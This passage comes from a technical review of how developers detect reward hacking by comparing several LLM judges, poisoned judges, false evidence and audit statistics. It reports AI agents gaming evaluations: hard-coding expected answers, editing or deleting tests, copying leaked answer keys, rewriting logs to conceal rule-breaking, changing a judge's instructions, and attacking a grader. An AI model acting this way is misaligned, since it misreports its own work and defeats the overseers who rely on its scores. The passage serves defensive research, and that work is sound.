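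Tong and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a standard of comparison and did not test it as a detector. No published study appears to have tested whether comparing a compromised judge with unaffected ones reveals the compromise. The scores suggest that such a comparison can work when the inflation is large, but they don't give a detection rate or show whether it still works when an attacker keeps the inflation small to avoid notice.

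The study also shows what happens when judges share corrupted data. Tong and colleagues trained judges from three model families on one altered dataset.

| Base model | Average score before | Average score after | Share of answers given top marks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 1.53 | 4.81 | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.45 | 4.69 | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.51 | 4.90 | 94% |

If the three judges scored the same 80 answers, at least 81% of the answers must have received top marks from two or more judges, and at least 62% from all three. A panel of these judges would look diverse because three developers built the base models, but its members would usually agree on the false score. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers did not fall for any of the three. Only a judge that had not been trained on the altered dataset could have revealed the problem.

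A rare trigger also limits what an audit before deployment can find. Suppose a compromised judge misbehaves on one answer in 10,000. A developer who compares it with other judges on 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of including any such case. If the judges differ on 3% of answers anyway, that case will be one of about 31 disagreements. And if the trigger appears only in the attacker's own answers, an audit on ordinary answers cannot find it. The developer therefore has to compare the judges on the outputs that the compromised judge scores in real use.

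### Altered instructions and scoring code

An attacker can bias a judge without access to its weights. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes research in which changes to the rubric alone steered a judge's preferences, and the bias passed to models trained on those preferences. Developers usually give the whole panel the same rubric, so an altered rubric can mislead every judge at once, much as the lopsided medical rubrics did in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment.

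Scoring code can fail in the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports an accident in a system that automatically rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the scoring code couldn't read, and the code silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the judge's measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions. A person found the problem in an audit.

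A second judge with its own instructions and scoring code would have kept giving varied scores, and the long run of 3s would have stood out beside them. Three judges with the same broken instructions and the same code would all have scored 3 every time and never disagreed.

### When the evidence is false

Research on altered evidence predates most of the work on panels of LLM judges. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which an AI system interferes with several measurements to make a bad outcome look good. In one example, two cameras watch a diamond in a vault. If an AI hacks only one camera, the footage conflicts, but if it hacks both convincingly, the footage matches and nothing looks wrong. The paper calls a case where every measurement wrongly indicates success a *fake positive*.

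Their main idea was to use failed tampering, which leaves the measurements in conflict, to recognise tampering that succeeds. They first trained a language model to predict the measurements from a description of events. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to separate cases with conflicting measurements from trusted cases, where they knew no tampering had occurred. Finally, they tested whether the classifier could tell fake positives from real successes, even though the measurements agreed in both.

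This worked on some of the four datasets. It beat simple baselines on short programs that might remove a diamond from a vault, and it was the best method, though far from perfect, on stories about an AI with a profit target. On a dataset of programs and their test results, no method beat the simple baselines. One likely reason is that a program with ordinary bugs often passes some tests and fails others, so conflicting results are poor evidence of tampering.

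Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into fixed datasets, and no AI was trying to avoid detection. They warn that a policy in training has an incentive to produce no conflicts, which would leave the classifier without examples to learn from. A comment on *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the online post announcing the work, makes the more basic objection that nobody can build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks.

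A later method, described in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), deliberately creates disagreement. On trusted data, "the diamond is there" and "every measurement reports success" are either both true or both false, so a classifier could learn either rule. The method trains several classifiers that all fit the trusted data, then pushes them to disagree more confidently on the new cases where they already differ most. It performed competitively on Roger and colleagues' benchmark without using measurements from the untrusted cases. However, it requires assuming how often the rules give different answers, and it did poorly in other tests when the true rate was well below the assumed one. Someone still has to decide which classifier learned the right rule, for example by checking a few cases by hand.

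The records that judges read when they grade AI agents often include the agent's own account of its reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote that account in 800 records of web tasks and left the actions and observations unchanged. This raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Invented signs of progress misled judges more than changes of style did, and neither better prompts nor more computing time for the judge fully solved the problem.

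Judges from different developers share this weakness. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on records of 1,019 computer tasks that people had marked as successes or failures. Each judge saw the last five screenshots and the agent's account of its reasoning and actions. Every judge's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as a success.

The researchers then changed what the judges saw. Removing the agent's text changed 22.7% of verdicts. Altering the screenshots changed 5% to 7%, no more than running the same judge twice on the same record. The text was useful, since accuracy fell by 7.2 points without it, but a panel that reads it depends heavily on a source the agent controls. A majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone.

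Evidence can also go missing by accident. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes software that dropped every structured tool call from agents' records before judges read them, leaving 53 of 60 steps blank. The omission affected the judges' answers, but they did not identify the missing calls. Two independently written checkers for the records both accepted a tool result with no matching call.

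### Three kinds of check on programming agents

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared checks that examine different evidence. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with some test cases and the script that runs them. The agents could read and edit everything in the folder, so they could cheat by storing the expected answers in their programs or by changing the tests. The main comparison covered OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI.

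One check ran the finished program on hidden tests, another looked for changes to the test files, and an LLM judge read the problem and the submitted program. People reviewed the cases that any of these flagged. The first two rows of the table cover all three agents. The last row gives the results with GPT-5 as the judge and covers only Codex and Claude Code.

| Check | Flags that weren't cheating | What it missed |
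|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 4 honest solutions that were too slow or missed an unusual case | 3 shortcuts by Claude Code that passed every test without solving the problem |
| Changes to test files | Several deletions by Gemini after its correct solution had passed | Any cheating confined to the program itself |
| LLM judge | 3 solutions, mostly borderline | 2 cases on a problem with a faulty test |

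Of the 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, seven were cheating, three were shortcuts and four were honest. Some agents stored a few expected answers and still failed the visible tests, so a developer who examined only passing solutions would have missed these cases.

One Gemini run shows why the checks needed different evidence. Gemini removed the time limit from the test script, which the researchers counted as cheating, but its final program was correct and passed the hidden tests. An LLM judge that read only the program couldn't detect the edit, but the file check could.

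Gabor and colleagues tried seven LLM judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. On the nine problems where the tests were faulty or rejected some valid answers, six of the judges each missed two cases of cheating and the seventh missed three. Both of GPT-5's misses were on a problem with an incorrect test, and many of the other judges missed cheating there too. The judges had not seen the tests, so a program written to match the wrong expected answer could look like an honest mistake. Another judge with the same inputs would probably make the same error.

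LLM judges did very well on the other 145 problems, where Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4.1 made no errors. Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests added little. That result is based on only 12 confirmed cases of cheating, all in short contest programs, and other researchers have found LLM judges less reliable on larger codebases. Reviewers also couldn't check every unflagged solution, so the count could omit cheating that escaped all three checks.

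### A perfect score that exposed the leak

In the accident described earlier, the judge's instructions were at fault. Wahi also reports cases where the judge worked correctly but the evidence no longer showed what the developer thought it showed. In early tests on commercial contracts, the agents under evaluation could read stored results from previous evaluations, which included the expected answers. They copied those answers and passed all 47 cases. Without the stored files, the same system passed 68.1%. The pattern appeared in six sets of tests, where scores fell from 100% to between 35.3% and 88.9%.

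More judges would not have caught the copying, because the copied answers matched the answer key. A badly written test case exposed the leak. Its expected answer classed an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation. No honest analysis would reach that conclusion, yet the agents passed the case. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. An agent that copied selectively could avoid detection by failing the impossible case.

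Wrong labels can also mislead an accurate judge. In another of Wahi's systems, a data-processing error reversed some human labels. An agent correctly reported that a contract lacked required tax clauses, but the judge followed the wrong label and marked the report as a mistake. The system that was improving the agent then deleted the agent's correct tax rules. Any panel working from that label would have agreed with the judge. Wahi's evidence comes from small, private test sets and a single model family, so it shows that these failures happen but not how common they are.

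### Giving judges different evidence

A developer who wants protection against false evidence should vary what the judges read as well as which models read it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats these as separate choices. It points out that having reviewers read a proposed prompt change can't replace testing how the system behaves after the change.

Suppose a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug and that all tests pass. Judge A reads the report, judge B reruns the tests on a clean copy, and judge C reads the program. If the agent invented the test results, A accepts and B rejects. If it stored the expected answers in the program, A and B may both accept, but C can find the stored answers. Three judges built on different models could accept the work in both cases if they read only the report.

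This protection requires evidence that the agent can't alter. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build other agents, an LLM judge inspected each run with a checklist. Some attacking agents broke the rules and then rewrote the logs to hide it, and others changed the judge's instructions or bypassed the judge. Keeping two logs in the same writable folder doesn't solve this, because an attacker who can alter one can alter both.

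The extra evidence must also affect the verdict. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that giving each judge different screenshots would add little if all of them still relied on the agent's text. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gave five judge models the full task specification, which was more than the agent had seen. None could reliably tell false successes from real ones. The best score in any version of the test was 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Claude Sonnet scored 0.640 without the specification and 0.632 with it. Rerunning the tests avoids this problem because the program's behavior determines the verdict directly, without a model weighing the evidence.

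## Setting a disagreement alarm and measuring how well it works

Essays, medical advice and many other outputs have no tests to rerun, so a developer has to use the judges' scores to decide which ones a person should review. A disagreement alarm is a rule for making that decision. The developer has to do some preparation before training begins, and needs an outside check to measure how well the alarm works.

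### Before training starts

The developer first keeps at least one judge out of the reward. If every judge contributes to the reward, training pushes their scores together and the disagreement that the alarm relies on disappears. Other uses of the held-out judge can also weaken the alarm. For example, a developer who runs training 20 times and keeps the run that the held-out judge scores highest is also optimising against that judge, though less strongly than by training on its scores.

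The judges' scores then need a common scale. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repair faults in running software, then asked four LLM judges to check the records of 3,000 attempts for signs of cheating. Each judge gave a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.3 or more counted as a flag. The percentages below cover the 2,272 attempts that all four judges scored.

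| Judge | Attempts flagged | Attempts the judge refused to score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 138 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 696 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 11 |

An alarm that went off whenever these judges' verdicts differed would flag more than half of the attempts. Yet GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 scored the attempts in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.85, the highest of any pair. They put attempts in the same category (honest, suspicious or exploit) only 51% of the time, mostly because they disagreed about the boundaries between categories. Fu and colleagues caution that none of this shows which judge is more accurate.

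One remedy is to convert each score to a percentile among outputs that the same judge scored before training. An output at the 99th percentile for the training judge and the 50th for a held-out judge then stands out, regardless of how strict each judge is. The comparison outputs have to predate training, as do the prompt averages used to correct for offsets.

Even judges built the same way need their scores put on a common scale. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and compared their scores for the same answers. The median variance ranged from 3.8 to 5.1 across four kinds of prompt, a standard deviation of about two points. Part of that variance was a constant offset between models, and the rest was real disagreement about which answer was better.

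Judges may be most likely to refuse to score records that look like a cyberattack, and some serious cheating looks like one. In an earlier version of Fu and colleagues' tasks, an agent ran its own code on another machine in the system and attacked the grader. An alarm that ignores refusals could miss such cases, so it makes sense to treat a refusal as a reason for review.

### Ordinary disagreement

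Many judges give a different score when they grade the same output again. The developer measures this noise by running each judge several times on the same outputs. If each of J judges has variance s² between runs, noise alone contributes s²(J − 1)/J to the average disagreement, as defined by the earlier formula.

Suppose three judges give the same score on average, but each judge's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. Their average D would be 0.67. Averaging four runs of each judge would cut that to 0.17.

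Judges also disagree for reasons other than tampering or exploitation, and they do so more on some tasks than on others. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI agents to build models that predict values in a table of data. Each task had a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether the agent had cheated in each of 1,258 runs, using records that included the hidden score. They agreed on 93.6% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.872.

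| Planted shortcut | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data come from the same sources, such as the same users | 96.7% | 0.89 |
| Test data include near-copies of training data | 97.6% | 0.94 |
| Labels are coin flips, so only overfitting can beat 50% | 86.4% | 0.52 |

The coin-flip task produced 57 of the 81 disagreements. A run can score slightly above 50% by luck, and the judges differed on how far above 50% was suspicious. GPT-5.4 flagged 88 runs and Claude flagged 49, including 41 that GPT-5.4 also flagged. An alarm with one threshold for all three tasks would go off most often on the coin-flip task, where a disagreement usually meant only that one judge was stricter. Each kind of task therefore needs its own baseline.

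The overall disagreement rate of 6.4% is also hard to interpret without repeated runs. When Sun and colleagues' judges graded the same record of a computer task twice, they changed their verdicts at about that rate.

### Single outputs and trends

For a single output, the developer can measure disagreement by the spread of the scores, D, or by whether the verdict is split if the judges only accept or reject. Neither measure shows whether the training judge was more favorable than the others. D is 5.6 if the training judge gives an answer 9 and two held-out judges give it 4, and also if the training judge gives 4 and the others give 9. Only the first pattern suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge. A better statistic for detecting exploitation is the training judge's score minus the held-out judges' average, which is 5 in the first case and −5 in the second.

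The developer can also average this gap over many outputs at each checkpoint and track the average through training. Suppose ordinary differences between the judges give the gap a standard deviation of two points, and the policy learns a behavior that widens it by half a point on every output. That shift is too small to notice in any single output, but the average of 400 outputs has a standard error of only 0.1, so the shift is easy to detect against a well-measured baseline.

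But averages can hide rare events. If one output in 400 contains a hidden trigger that causes a six-point gap, the average gap changes by only 0.015 points. A developer worried about tampering also has to monitor individual outputs.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked a trend of this kind. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical rrubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to a separate medical benchmark. Claude cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so it was affordable for these checks but not for grading every training answer.

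Both scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points.

A gap of 29 points could mean that GPT-4o-mini is more generous. Yang and colleagues therefore ignored the size of the gap and looked at whether the two scores moved apart. A constant bias shifts all of a judge's scores up or down by the same amount, so it can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. Claude's errors could also have changed as the policy's style did, so the researchers examined which criteria GPT-4o-mini was wrongly crediting and how the answers had changed. In both cases, they found evidence of formulaic shortcuts in the answers rather than a new bias in Claude.

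### What else widens the gap

A widening gap is weaker evidence than a falling held-out score, because a difference in the judges' strictness can also widen the gap. Suppose two judges measure quality perfectly, but one passes answers with a quality of at least 5 and the other requires at least 8. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, and honest training raises the average.

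| Average quality | Lenient judge passes | Strict judge passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 0% | 9 points |
| 6 | 75% | 9% | 66 points |
| 9 | over 99% | 75% | 25 points |

The gap grows by 57 points without any exploitation and then shrinks. Both pass rates keep rising, whereas exploitation tends to make the held-out judge's score stall or fall.

*SeekJudge* (2026) compares three training judges for agents that operate a computer. A rule-based program also checked every attempt, so the researchers could see how much of the rise in each judge's pass rate was real. These are the changes over 75 training steps, averaged over three applications.

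| Training judge | Rise in judge's pass rate | Rise in true pass rate | Unconfirmed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

OS-Themis was just strict, although the size of its disagreement with the program looks alarming by itself. It passed too few attempts, and the gap hardly changed, from 17 points at the start to 14 at the end. By contrast, five-sixths of the apparent progress with CUAJudge was false.

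New topics can also widen the gap, since judges disagree more about some subjects than others. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint prevents this. Longer answers are harder to control for because the policy determines their length, but the developer can compare the judges on answers of similar length. If the gap remains, length doesn't explain it. If the gap disappears, the policy may be exploiting the training judge's preference for long answers, so someone still needs to read the answers.

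### Setting the threshold

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the reviewers can handle. For single outputs, the developer measures the gap on outputs from before training and picks a value that, say, 1% of them exceed. Similar outputs should then set off the alarm about 1% of the time. This takes a large baseline, because with 200 outputs, only two determine where the 1% threshold falls.

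A threshold set for one judge can work badly for another. *RH-Detect* (2026) compares six language models as detectors of reward hacking. With a common cut-off of 0.5, GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35% of the honest responses.

Tuning on a few examples is also risky. Wahi adjusted a judge's instructions until its ratings matched people's on 80% of 15 software projects. With the same instructions, the judge matched people on only 51.9% of the full set of 54, which included those 15. If it rated the original 15 the same as before, it matched people on about 41% of the other 39.

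A common rule for trends flags a checkpoint when the gap is more than two standard deviations above its baseline average. If the noise is normally distributed and independent between checkpoints, a healthy run has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint and a 68% chance of at least one over 50 checkpoints. Requiring two flagged checkpoints in a row, as Lyu and colleagues did to determine when exploitation began, lowers the 68% to about 2.5%.

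Those figures apply only if the developer knows the baseline precisely. If the average and standard deviation come from only five checkpoints, the chance of a false alarm at each later checkpoint is about 7%.

### What a flag is worth

Most flags will be false alarms if exploits are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 outputs exploit the training judge, and the alarm catches 80% of these but also goes off on 10% of honest outputs. It would then correctly flag 160 exploits and raise 980 false alarms.

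| | Exploits | Honest outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flags, or 14%, point to actual exploits. The alarm is still useful, because 1,140 outputs picked at random would contain only about 23 exploits. But a developer who punished the policy for every flagged output would do so wrongly about six times out of seven.

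The share of flags that mark actual exploits depends heavily on how common exploits are and on the false-alarm rate. The table assumes the alarm catches 80% of exploits in every case, although a stricter threshold would usually catch fewer.

| Outputs that are exploits | False-alarm rate | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 10% | 14% |
| 2% | 1% | 62% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% |

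Flags are therefore least reliable early in training, when an exploit is still rare and catching it would do the most good.

### Auditing the outputs that judges agree on

To estimate how many exploits the alarm misses, the developer has to use an outside check on a random sample of the outputs on which the judges agreed, as well as reviewing the flagged ones. Flagged outputs alone can't provide this estimate, which is why Gabor and colleagues' count of cheating by programming agents is only a minimum.

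If a fraction p of those outputs are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no wrong ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the judges' shared error rate were 5%, a developer who checked 59 unanimous outputs would have a 4.8% chance (0.95^59) of finding no errors. Finding none therefore rules out a shared error rate above 5% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a lower rate takes many more checks.

| Shared error rate to rule out | Outputs to check, with no errors found |
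|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A plan that allows for one error needs 93 outputs instead of 59 to rule out a rate above 5%.

In the example with 10,000 outputs, 40 of the 8,860 unflagged outputs are exploits, or 0.45%. A sample of 59 would miss all of them 77% of the time. It would take about 660 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. On Kohli's sentence pairs, 9% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, so 59 checks would almost certainly have found at least one.

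The developer can save effort by sampling only outputs that every judge scored highly, since an exploit helps the policy only if it scores well. The result then applies only to outputs of that kind. It also applies only to the policy that produced them, so the developer has to repeat the audit as training changes the policy.

An audit depends on the accuracy of its outside check, and people also find hard cases difficult to judge. Prasad and colleagues compared their two judges with a human reviewer on runs chosen mainly for their difficulty. On 23 of these runs, the judges agreed with each other and the reviewer reached a clear verdict. The judges' verdict matched the reviewer's on 18. The other five show that two frontier judges can agree on a verdict that a person rejects, but they are weak evidence of the usual error rate because the sample was not random.

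### Tests of disagreement as a detector

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran an early test of whether disagreement among reward models reveals their mistakes. They built a panel of reward models from the same pretrained language model, varying only the starting weights of the final layer and the sample of training data. For ground truth, they trained another reward model on a full set of human preferences between summaries and treated its predictions as correct. They then trained the panel on labels drawn from those predictions.

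The rank correlation between the panel's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. Adding members and using larger models helped only a little. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues' later results with different pretraining seeds support that explanation.

This early result doesn't settle how well disagreement detects exploits, because it came from ordinary summaries that no policy had optimised against these judges. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and quality on ordinary responses, but a strong one on responses from their attacker.

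A newer test, in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), used 500 good answers and 500 exploits, all with high scores from the training reward model. That model's average scores were nearly the same for both groups, at 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, separated the two groups more clearly, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34. A detector that used the reward model's internal activations separated them further, with averages of 0.89 and 0.21.

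A second reader clearly added information there. But average scores don't give a false-alarm rate. Half of the answers were also exploits, which makes a detector's flags look far more reliable than they would if only 2% were.

### Changing the output instead of the judge

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, look for exploitation by rewriting the output and scoring it again with the same judge. Their Evaluator Stress Test makes five versions with new formatting but the same content, and five with altered content but the same formatting. If F is the average fall in score after reformatting and C is the average fall after changing the content, the test computes

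G = F / (F + C)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose an answer scores 8, but only 5 on average without its bullet points and headings, and 7 when its content changes. F is 3, C is 1 and G is 0.75. The test flags anything above 0.6, so it would flag this answer as one that owes its score mostly to formatting.

The researchers combined this test with two other detectors and tried the combination on 1,200 human-labeled outputs. They also tried disagreement between judges as a detector on the same outputs. In the table, precision is the share of flags that were right, and recall is the share of exploits caught. The last column is calculated from the published figures and shows what the precision would be if only 2% of the outputs were exploits, rather than the 17% the paper reports for its test set.

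| Method | Precision | Recall | Precision if 2% are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between judges | 67% | 66% | about 17% |
| Stress test with two other detectors | 72% | 75% | about 20% |

The paper's abstract reports 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall for the combination, but these figures match the results for summaries graded by GPT-4. Across all four tasks, precision is 71.7% and recall is 75.2%. On either set of figures, the combination does modestly better than disagreement, and most of its flags would be false alarms if exploits were rare.

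Akter and colleagues report that their system gave a warning about three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. That claim is hard to assess because the warnings in their main example came at checkpoints 3 and 4. They describe the first five checkpoints as the calibration phase, so the system should still have been learning its baseline at that point.

The stress test misses different exploits from those a panel misses. It caught 76% of exploits that depended on formatting, but only 14% of confident falsehoods, 12% of flattering answers and 18% of invented citations. Reformatting an answer doesn't remove an invented book, so the history judge from earlier would still overrate it. The researchers' correlation tracker caught 67% to 71% of these last three kinds of exploit, but it is an outside check, because it measures how closely the judge's scores match human ratings.

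On the other hand, the stress test doesn't need a judge that dissents. Even if every judge on a panel overrates bullet points, removing the bullet points would still lower the scores. A developer could reasonably use both methods.

### Planting known exploits

The simplest way to measure how many exploits an alarm catches is to mix known exploits into ordinary outputs. If the alarm flags 80 of 100 planted exploits, its estimated catch rate for exploits of that kind is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. Lyu and colleagues' 14 degenerate strings could serve as a starting set for math judges.

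Researchers can test whether an alarm notices exploitation as it develops by planting a flaw in the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a judge that added a bonus to any answer with a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so the difference between the two scores showed exactly how much the policy was gaining from the flaw.

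They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy in eight such settings, and it exploited the flaw in six. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had each passed a threshold. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common date. The dates ranged from step 68 to step 478. In one run, the choice of thresholds alone moved the date from step 301 to step 443, so whether an alarm counts as early depends partly on how researchers define the start.

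These runs are an easier test than real training. The score without the bonus acts as a held-out judge that is identical to the training judge except for the planted flaw. A real held-out judge would also differ from the training judge in many harmless ways, and the alarm would have to distinguish the exploit from those differences.

A good test also needs a run in which the alarm should stay silent. Lyu and colleagues built one judge to accept any answer that wasn't in the required box, and the policy was exploiting it by step 150. They also had a run in which the policy started without any planted strings and no exploitation appeared. Wang and colleagues' two settings without exploitation could also be used to check that the alarm stays silent.

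An alarm that catches planted exploits may not catch unknown ones, because developers can only plant what they have thought of. They may also have chosen the held-out judges because those judges reject the planted exploits. Suppose half of the real exploits resemble the planted ones and the alarm catches 80% of those, while the other half fool every judge. The alarm then catches only 40% of real exploits, but a test on planted ones would show 80%. In Akter and colleagues' results, a test that caught three-quarters of formatting exploits caught fewer than one in five of the other kinds they tried.

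Testers can hold back some kinds of planted exploit while choosing the judges and the threshold, then use them only for the final test. This gives a fairer estimate, but someone still has to invent those exploits. A random audit of unanimous outputs doesn't require anyone to guess what an exploit will look like, as long as the outside check can detect a bad answer.
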